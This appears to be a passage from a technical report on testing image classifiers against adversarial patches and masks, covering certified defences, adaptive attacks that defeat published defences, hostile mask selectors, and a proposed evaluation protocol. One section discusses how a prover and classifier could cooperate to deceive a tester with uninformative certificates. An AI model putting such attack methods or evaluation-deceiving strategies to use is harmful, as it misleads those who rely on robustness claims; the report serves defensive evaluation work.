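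With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. It certified 62.1% of the photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% against a patch 64 pixels wide, and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

The guarantee depends on the shape and number of patches as well as their size. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. The test did not include the irregular, pixel-level masks that can cut one digit out of another.

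### Training on the worst pair

PatchCleanser uses a classifier that must give the same prediction when two square masks cover parts of the image. Xiang and colleagues trained it with Cutout, hiding two random 128-pixel squares in each 224-pixel training image. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the classifier still failed on some masked images in which enough of the object was visible to recognise it, so they trained it on the most damaging pair of masks instead of random squares.

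Finding that pair exactly takes 45 passes through the network for every training image with nine masks, or 666 with 36. Their greedy search first finds the single mask with the highest loss, then the worst second mask to pair with it. This takes 9 + 8 = 17 passes with nine masks, or 36 + 35 = 71 with 36. A faster version searches with the large squares and then tries only the four smaller ones that together cover the worst large square. It finds difficult pairs for both mask sets in 26 passes.

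On ImageNet, this training raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3% with 36 masks, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. Choosing the masks by search seems to help. For a ResNet with nine masks, certified accuracy was 45.1% after training on random masks from the set and 46.9% after covering the regions that an explanation method marked as important. It was 51.2% with the fast greedy search, close to the 51.6% from an exhaustive search.

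Saha and colleagues suggest that covering the important regions worked less well because a mask also adds long, straight edges, whose effect on the classifier depends on where they fall. They train the network to ignore those edges, but a boundary rule would need the same network to detect them and treat them as a sign that something may be missing.

### Newer certified results

*PatchCURE* (2023) can apply PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round and has the highest figures. The table compares results on ImageNet.

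| Defence | Clean accuracy (2% setting) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser with greedy training, vision transformer | 82.0% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

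CertMask places its masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the classifier's predictions for the masked images all agree, CertMask returns that prediction. If they disagree and one class has exactly six predictions, it returns that class, assuming those predictions came from the six covering masks. Otherwise it returns the majority prediction.

The theorems in the paper's main text concern how many masks are necessary and where to put them. They don't prove that this voting rule returns the right class, and a counterexample is easy to construct. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the six that cover the patch produce the correct class, "dog", and the other 1,170 produce "cat". "Dog" wins because it has exactly six votes. But if the patch is slightly less effective, so that a mask hiding most of it also produces "dog", then "dog" has seven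 votes, no class has six, and the defence returns the majority answer, "cat".

The CertMask figures are best treated as unconfirmed until a proof covers the voting rule. They may be high partly because one round of masking hides less of each image than two rounds. The results based on PatchCleanser's proof are lower but more reliable. CertMask's claimed saving in computation also depends on the number of masks, since PatchCleanser with 36 masks never needs more than 666 distinct images.

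### Checking every shade of a cover

A guarantee can also come from analysing the network mathematically instead of surrounding it with a voting procedure. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) studied how difficult this analysis is for networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1, when a rectangular cover can be anywhere in the image.

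If each covered pixel can take any value independently of the others, deciding whether some cover changes the classifier's answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof builds a network that evaluates a logical formula, with one pixel for each variable, so finding a pattern that changes the answer amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula. The cover in this proof fills the whole image, so the result doesn't settle how hard the problem is for small covers.

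If the cover has a single uniform colour c, the problem becomes much easier. For a cover in a fixed position, each neuron in the first layer receives

z = a · c + b

where a and b depend on the network's weights and the visible pixels. The neuron's output can change only where z crosses zero, at c = −b/a. Between these points, every first-layer output stays constant, and so does everything after it. The verifier therefore needs to test only one colour in each interval.

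In one of Goyal and Dutta's examples, two neurons receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. Their outputs change at c = −1 and c = −1.5, which divides the possible values of c into three intervals, so testing one colour from each is enough. A digit image with a 14 by 14 pixel cover has 225 possible cover positions, and a first layer of 500 neurons gives at most 501 intervals for each. About 113,000 test images would therefore be enough to check every position and shade.

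The paper contains no experiments, and the shortcut relies on outputs that jump between two values. Most image classifiers have neurons with continuous outputs, so their answers could change between the tested colours. The method is still relevant to fragments, because a uniform cover is a rectangular mask with a constant fill value. For a binarized classifier with a "don't know" output, a developer could use the same intervals to check that no rectangular cover of any shade turns an 8 into a "3", while still accepting "don't know" as an answer.

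### What a patch can hide, it can also draw

Certified defences can't avoid the ambiguity between fragments. A patch large enough to cover the left strokes of an 8 can also add those strokes to a 3. If the patch matches the ink and the page, the altered 3 is identical to a real 8. A defence certified on the 3 must label that image "3", so it will misclassify the real 8. The conflict comes from the size of the patch, so a better classifier can't resolve it.

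PatchCleanser's condition leads to the same conflict with somewhat smaller patches, because it hides larger squares and uses two of them. If some pair of masks hides every difference between a 3 and an 8, the two masked images are identical and the classifier can't label both correctly, so at most one of the two digits can meet the condition.

This may help explain a gap in the results of Saha and colleagues, who tested the same type of network with 36 masks against a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers. Both datasets have ten classes and small images. Clean accuracy was similar, at 98.8% for the objects in CIFAR-10 and 97.1% for the digits, but certified accuracy was 92.0% for the objects and only 76.8% for the digits. Masks that turn one digit into another would produce such a gap, but so would masks that hide a small digit completely, and the published figures don't separate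 the two causes.

If a system can abstain, one round of masks is enough for a weaker guarantee, that a patch can't make the system name a wrong class. Suppose that every mask on the clean image leads to either the right class or "don't know", and that the system names a class only if all the masked images agree on it. For any patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The answer under that mask can't be a wrong class, whatever the patch contains, so the masked images can't all agree on one.

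The Minority Reports defence offers a similar guarantee, but it can raise an alarm instead of naming a class. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, its certified accuracy against a 2% patch reached 74.3%. That figure counts detected attacks as successes, so it isn't directly comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. When both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, their certified accuracy was roughly 60%. Xiang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

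Adding a boundary rule to such a system could also make it abstain on a clean, complete digit. If one of the masks hides the left strokes of an 8, a boundary-aware classifier should answer "don't know" for that masked image, and the system would then abstain. The developer could ignore abstentions when counting agreement, but that would break the guarantee. A patch could make every other masked image look like a "3", and the one masked image that revealed the problem would be ignored because the classifier abstained on it. No one appears to have tested this combination.

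### The price of a coverage threshold

The simplest boundary rule makes the classifier abstain whenever boundary coverage is below a threshold. The following example uses invented numbers to show how one could count the rule's benefits and drawbacks. In the example, the classifier estimates coverage perfectly. The test set has 1,000 ordinary images, some partly covered by chance, and 100 fragments that an attacker chose because they fool the classifier.

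| Boundary coverage | Ordinary images, right class | Ordinary images, wrong class | Fragments, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 680 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% to just under 80% | 170 | 30 | 45 |
| Below 50% | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Without a rule, the classifier gets 910 of the 1,000 ordinary images right and all 100 fragments wrong. A threshold of 50% removes the bottom row. The classifier then gives 60 fewer right answers on ordinary images, which lowers its accuracy on them from 91% to 85%, and 90 fewer wrong answers overall, including 50 on fragments.

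A threshold of 80% removes the middle row too. Accuracy drops to 68%, and only five fragments still fool the classifier. In total, it loses 230 right answers and avoids 165 wrong ones. Compared with the lower threshold, this one loses another 170 right answers and avoids another 75 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention.

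Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If there are no fragments, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% still loses 170 right answers and avoids only 30 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to be about 5.7 times as harmful as the loss of a right one. The higher threshold might suit a system that can pass difficult images to a person. A driverless car that brakes whenever it abstains would probably need the lower threshold, or none.

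A rule that required only the stretches of boundary that distinguish one class from another, like the rule for clock digits, could recover some of the 170 lost answers. For example, a car with a third of its outline hidden behind a lamp post may still not resemble any other class in the list. However, no one appears to have compiled or learned which stretches distinguish the classes in photographs.

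## Testing against an adversary who knows the defence

In the last example, only five fragments got past the 80% coverage threshold, but the attacker hadn't designed the others to pass it. An attacker who knew about the threshold would look for fragments with 81% coverage. A robustness score depends on the attacker as well as the classifier, and a weak attacker can make a poor defence look good.

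An *adaptive attack* is one the attacker designs for a finished defence, knowing fully how it works. Most of the evidence for testing with adaptive attacks comes from attacks that change pixels slightly, but testers can make the same mistakes with masks.

### Defences that only beat familiar attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed that each could resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, as the Canny edge detector does. The attacker's search for images that fool the network then stalls, although such images still exist. Athalye and colleagues got around this problem and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

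Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The developers wrote their own attack for this format and trained the network on the images it produced. Under that attack, which could change each brightness value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale, the network classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in the encoding with a smooth slope when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network without the encoding, trained against a standard attack, kept about 50%. The encoded network did worse because the attack used in its training was too weak.

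In the developers' own results, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the encoded network cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the attack with full access was evidently not working properly.

Defensive distillation, an older training method, is suspect for a similar reason. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Gradients that small would stop a gradient-based search even if the network were no harder to fool.

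Two years later, most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

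One of the thirteen, ME-Net, resembles the methods in this report because it hides random pixels and reconstructs them before classifying the image. The developers' attack calculated each step from a single random choice of missing pixels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 choices, which cut accuracy from 35% to 15% for a normally trained version and from 50% to 32% for one trained on attacked images. If the fill is random noise, a hostile selector should also average over many draws, or it may find a mask that works with only one of them.

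### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

An attacker's objective is harder to specify when the classifier can abstain. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence in which an ordinary network names a class, and a separate detector for that class can then reject the image. Once the network gave a wrong answer, the attack used by the defence's developers tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. It could therefore raise the "cat" detector's score while the network was answering "dog", even though only the "dog" detector could then reject the image.

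Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the network predict it, and raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result for each image. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For a version that classifies using only the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%. In both tests the detectors wrongly rejected 5% of clean images.

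Morgana's loss in the Merlin-Arthur game may have a similar weakness when there are more than two classes. The loss rises as the combined probability of the right class and "don't know" falls, regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. The table shows two invented masks for the same 8.

| Arthur's probabilities | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | 30% | 42% |
| "8" | 5% | 10% |
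| "3" | 20% | 48% |
| Other digits | 45%, none above 20% | 0% |
| Morgana's loss | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Arthur's answer | "don't know" | "3" |

A search that maximises Morgana's loss prefers mask A, which fails, to mask B, which succeeds. To test a finished classifier, a better objective for a target class t is

L = s_t − max(sᵢ), taken over every other answer i, including "don't know"

where s is the network's raw score for each answer. L is positive exactly when the classifier names the target class. If a separate network estimates boundary coverage, the search can first make L slightly positive and then raise the estimated coverage until the image passes the check.

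### Four kinds of hostile selector

A tester can look for hostile masks in four main ways.

| Selector | Best use | Meaning of a failed attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | small sets of masks | no allowed mask works on that image | impossible for free-form masks |
| Random search | checking the other methods | masks that work are probably rare | misses rare masks |
| Per-image optimisation | testing a finished classifier | this search found no mask | can stall on poor gradients |
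| Trained network | fast attacks during training | the network produced no working mask | can stop learning |

Exhaustive search is realistic for small tables of data. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census records with 14 columns, for which there are 3,432 ways to show exactly seven columns and 9,908 ways to show seven or fewer. A clock digit has only 128 possible masks. Even for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, a tester could try all 164,836 possible rectangular windows, though there are far too many free-form masks to test each one.

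Random search needs no gradients, so a defence can't mislead it by disrupting them. If a share f of the allowed masks would fool the classifier, the probability of finding at least one in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one mask in 10,000 works, 30,000 random tries have about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one of the 225 positions of a 14 by 14 window works, 50 tries have about a 20% chance of finding it. When only one of K possible masks works, the chance of finding it in n tries is close to n/K if n is small relative to K. Wäldchen and colleagues give a related bound for random search as K/n, which looks inverted, since it would imply better results from fewer tries. Random search is still a poor main test for free-form masks, because scattered random pixels hardly ever isolate the strokes of a 3.

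Per-image optimisation uses the gradient to choose pixels. At each step, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the k pixels that should raise the loss most if shown, and moves the mask partway towards showing only those. The intermediate masks contain fractions, so a white ink pixel with a mask value of 0.5 and a fill of 0.3 appears with a brightness of 0.65. No binary mask can produce that grey, and an attack that relies on it may fail when the search rounds the mask at the end. A tester could continue from the rounded mask by swapping one visible pixel for one hidden pixel and keeping any swap that helps. With 64 of 784 pixels visible, each round has 46,080 possible swaps.

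A trained network is the fastest of the four once training is over. But the Merlin-Arthur experiments showed that a hostile U-Net can deteriorate when Arthur is hard to fool, and then miss weaknesses that a per-image search finds at once. High soundness against a trained network may therefore mean only that the network stopped learning. Turan and colleagues measured 99.65% soundness on ImageNet against a trained U-Net, so a search on each image might well have produced a lower figure.

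To avoid this, a tester can freeze the finished classifier and run a new attack search for every image. The test should also drop the small penalty that Wäldchen and colleagues put on each pixel a selector shows. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to leave out extra loss terms unless they are necessary, and this one only makes Morgana's search less focused on fooling Arthur.

### Signs that the search has failed

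Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack isn't working properly. The right-hand column adapts them to masks, but the adaptation is untested.

| Warning sign when changing pixels | Equivalent for masks |
|---|---|
| A single step does better than many steps | Showing the k pixels with the largest gradients does better than the full search |
| An attacker without gradients does better than one with them | Masks made for another classifier do better than masks made for this one |
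| An attack with no limit on the changes sometimes fails | The search fails in a case where success should be easy |
| Random sampling finds images that the search missed | Random masks fool the classifier where the search did not |
| Larger changes don't raise the success rate | A higher limit on visible pixels lowers the success rate |

For the third check, a tester can use masks with a black fill, which can make part of an 8 look like a complete 3. Some of these masks should usually fool a classifier that recognises ordinary 3s. If the search finds no mask that does, the tester should repair the search before trusting its results with a grey fill.

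The last check depends on how the tester defines the pixel limit. In the experiments of Wäldchen and colleagues, the final mask always shows exactly k pixels. Showing more pixels can hurt a hostile selector, because some may reveal the true class. If the limit is instead *at most* 300 pixels, an attacker can still use a mask that shows 100, so the score should count every successful mask with 300 pixels or fewer.

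### When the hostile selector is too weak

The guarantee on the precision of Merlin's features holds only if Morgana can find those features about as reliably as Merlin does. To show what can go wrong otherwise, Wäldchen and colleagues use a dataset based on the *subset-sum problem*, in which one must find numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

In a small version, each image in class A has three bright pixels with values that add up to 15, such as 2, 4 and 9. Each image has a partner in class B with the same three bright pixels and several others, such as 7, 12 and 14. Merlin shows all three bright pixels for class A and any four for class B. Arthur always classifies Merlin's masked images correctly by answering "A" if the visible values add up to 15, "B" if he sees four bright pixels, and "don't know" otherwise.

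To fool Arthur with the class B image, Morgana has to find the three pixels that add up to 15. There are only 20 ways to choose three of six bright pixels, but about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of 100, and no known algorithm solves every problem of this kind efficiently. Merlin's task stays easy because the class A image contains only the pixels he needs to show.

If Morgana always fails, completeness and soundness are both 100%. The pixels 2, 4 and 9 occur in one image of each class, so their precision is 50%. The features for class B have a precision of 100%, so the average is 75% if the classes are equally common. A tester who assumed that Morgana was as capable as Merlin would wrongly conclude that Merlin's features have a precision of 100%.

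A tester could sometimes avoid the hard search by reusing Merlin's masks. In this example, the tester would record every set of pixels Merlin showed for class A and check whether the class B image contains any of them. This works if the image's partner is in the tester's collection. For digits, applying Merlin's masks for 1,000 images of 3s to 1,000 images of 8s would take a million classifications and no gradients. The strokes wouldn't match exactly, but a classifier that tolerates different handwriting might accept some of them.

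Wäldchen and colleagues suggest giving Morgana more steps or more starting points than Merlin when both use a search. That is a minimum for the precision guarantee. To claim that a classifier resists attackers in general, a tester needs the strongest search available, because a real attacker isn't limited to features that Merlin could have found.

### How hard it is to deceive a strong tester

Merlin and Arthur could also deceive a tester whose hostile selector is perfect, by cooperating through features like the fish and fruit, which individually carry no information about the class. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies how hard such a strategy is to find. A *certificate* is any piece of evidence Merlin can show, and the deceivers want certificates with low precision while completeness and soundness stay high.

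The proof turns a known hard problem into this one. Given a network of points joined by lines, the known problem is to choose k points with as many lines between them as possible. Wäldchen makes each point an image outside the class. Each line becomes two images inside the class, and both contain the same two certificates:

- An informative certificate occurs only in those two images and has a precision of 1.
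- An uninformative certificate also occurs in the two outside images at the ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2.

If the required soundness lets Morgana fool Arthur on at most k outside images, Merlin tries to use as many uninformative certificates as possible while involving only k of those images. This is the same as choosing k points with the most lines between them. With k = 3, Merlin can use three uninformative certificates if the points form a triangle, but only two if they form a row.

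Finding the best deception is therefore NP-hard. Under a further unproven assumption, the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best, where m is the number of certificates. With 10,000 images and 225 windows per image, m is at most 2.25 million, so the factor is at most about 6. If the best deception lowered average precision from 100% to 50%, a result six times weaker would lower it only to about 92%. This calculation ignores constants, which matter at such sizes.

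The theorem concerns the hardest possible datasets, and Wäldchen stresses that typical ones may be easier. Training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers do it routinely. The result also assumes that Morgana, the hostile selector, plays perfectly. It therefore gives no protection against the subset-sum strategy, because the computational difficulty that can keep Merlin and Arthur from finding a deception can also keep Morgana from exposing it.

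### A protocol for masked inputs

The following protocol applies the lessons from pixel attacks to masks. Most of the steps specific to masks are proposals rather than established practice.

1. State the claim before testing. It should say which masks the attacker may use and who controls the fill, for example: "With a fill of 0.3, no connected mask makes the classifier name a wrong digit for more than 2% of the images of any digit." The attacker should have full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues also argue against limiting the attacker's computing time, since a slower attack doesn't make a defence more robust.
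2. Aim at every wrong class separately. With 10,000 digit images, nine targets and 200 steps per search, this takes 18 million steps for each combination of settings. With 1,000 classes, a tester could start with the wrong classes that already have the highest probabilities.
3. Vary the number of visible pixels from a handful to almost the whole image. If the left strokes of an 8 cover 40 pixels, a mask can hide only those and leave the other 744 visible. This shows the classifier as much blank page as possible and may be the best attack on a boundary rule.
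4. Use both free-form and connected masks. Free-form masks include all the connected ones, so a perfect free-form search would always do at least as well. If the connected search succeeds where the free-form search fails, the free-form search needs improvement.
5. Try several fill values, including the colour of the page, the colour of the ink, a grey and random noise. The main score should use the fill that the deployed system will use. The others show whether the classifier recognises hidden pixels in general or only one shade of grey.
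6. Score fragments and cut-out shapes separately. After a successful attack, apply the same mask and fill to a blank page. If the classifier still names the wrong digit, the outline of the mask is enough to fool it. If not, the attack needed the visible ink. A separate search on blank pages can measure how often the classifier sees a digit where there is none.
7. Combine all attacks image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on 12 of 100 images, another on 15, and five images are on both lists, the classifier failed on 22 images. Its soundness is 78%, not the 85% that the better attack gives by itself.
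8. Report right answers, abstentions and wrong answers in separate columns for each class, and give the soundness of the worst class as well as the average.

Abstentions need their own column because "don't know" is the best possible answer for a fragment that could be a 3 or an 8, but a failure for a complete 3. The tester should therefore report the same three columns for whole images, for masks from the helpful selector and for ordinary partly covered objects.

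If the developer changes the classifier after seeing the results, the tester needs to redesign the attacks too. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the final evaluation on test data. A tester should also choose the model on one set of images and measure it on another, because using the same images for both tends to make the final score too high. In the census experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues saved the model after every pass through the data and reported the one with the highest completeness among those with at least 90% soundness.

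### Sampling error

Even a perfect search measures soundness only on the images in the test set. Wäldchen and colleagues correct for the finite test set by adding √(ln(4/η) / (2N)), where the 4 accounts for two error rates in each of two classes. With 10,000 images (N) and 95% confidence (η = 0.05), the correction is √(4.38 / 20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A measured soundness error of 2% then supports the claim that the true error is at most about 3.5%. Halving the correction would take four times as many images.

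Since the guarantee uses the worse class, N should strictly be the number of images in each class. A set of 10,000 digit images has only about 1,000 of each digit, which raises the correction to 4.7 points. Covering both error rates for all ten digits replaces the 4 with a 20 and raises the correction to 5.5 points.

This formula gives a higher upper limit than necessary when errors are rare. Suppose a tester checks only 8s and finds 20 failures among 1,000 images. For that single error rate, the same kind of correction gives an upper limit of 5.9% at 95% confidence, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 2.9%. If the search finds no failures, the exact limit is about 0.3%.

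None of these corrections accounts for a weak search. If Morgana misses half of the images on which Arthur can be fooled, testing a million images will measure her success rate more precisely, but that rate will still be about half of what a perfect search would achieve.

### Failed searches and proofs

A mask that fools the classifier proves that an attacker can succeed on that image, but a failed search for such a mask is much weaker evidence that the classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

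A failed search for a stronger attack can still be good evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of the defence with separate detectors to zero, but they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely because the defence was simple and had nothing that should disrupt the gradients. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still describe their evaluation as empirical, because nobody has proved that the defence works.

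To prove robustness, the tester has to cover every allowed mask, either by trying them all or by using a mathematical argument like PatchCleanser's. The table shows what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One mask that works | An attacker can fool the classifier on this image |
| Searches that fail on 98% of the images | Soundness on these images is at most 98% |
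| A check of every allowed mask on each image | Exact soundness on these images, for these masks and this fill |
| The same check with a sampling correction | A lower limit on soundness for new images from the same source |

The second row gives an upper limit because a better search could find more failures but couldn't undo the ones already found. Developers often present such a figure as a lower limit.

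A tester can combine the two approaches. For a digit classifier, the tester could check all 164,836 rectangular windows on each of 10,000 images. This takes about 1.6 billion classifications, which is feasible for a small network, and would prove how the classifier performs on those images against every rectangular window with one fill value. For free-form masks, the tester could report only the strongest search and the share of images on which it failed.
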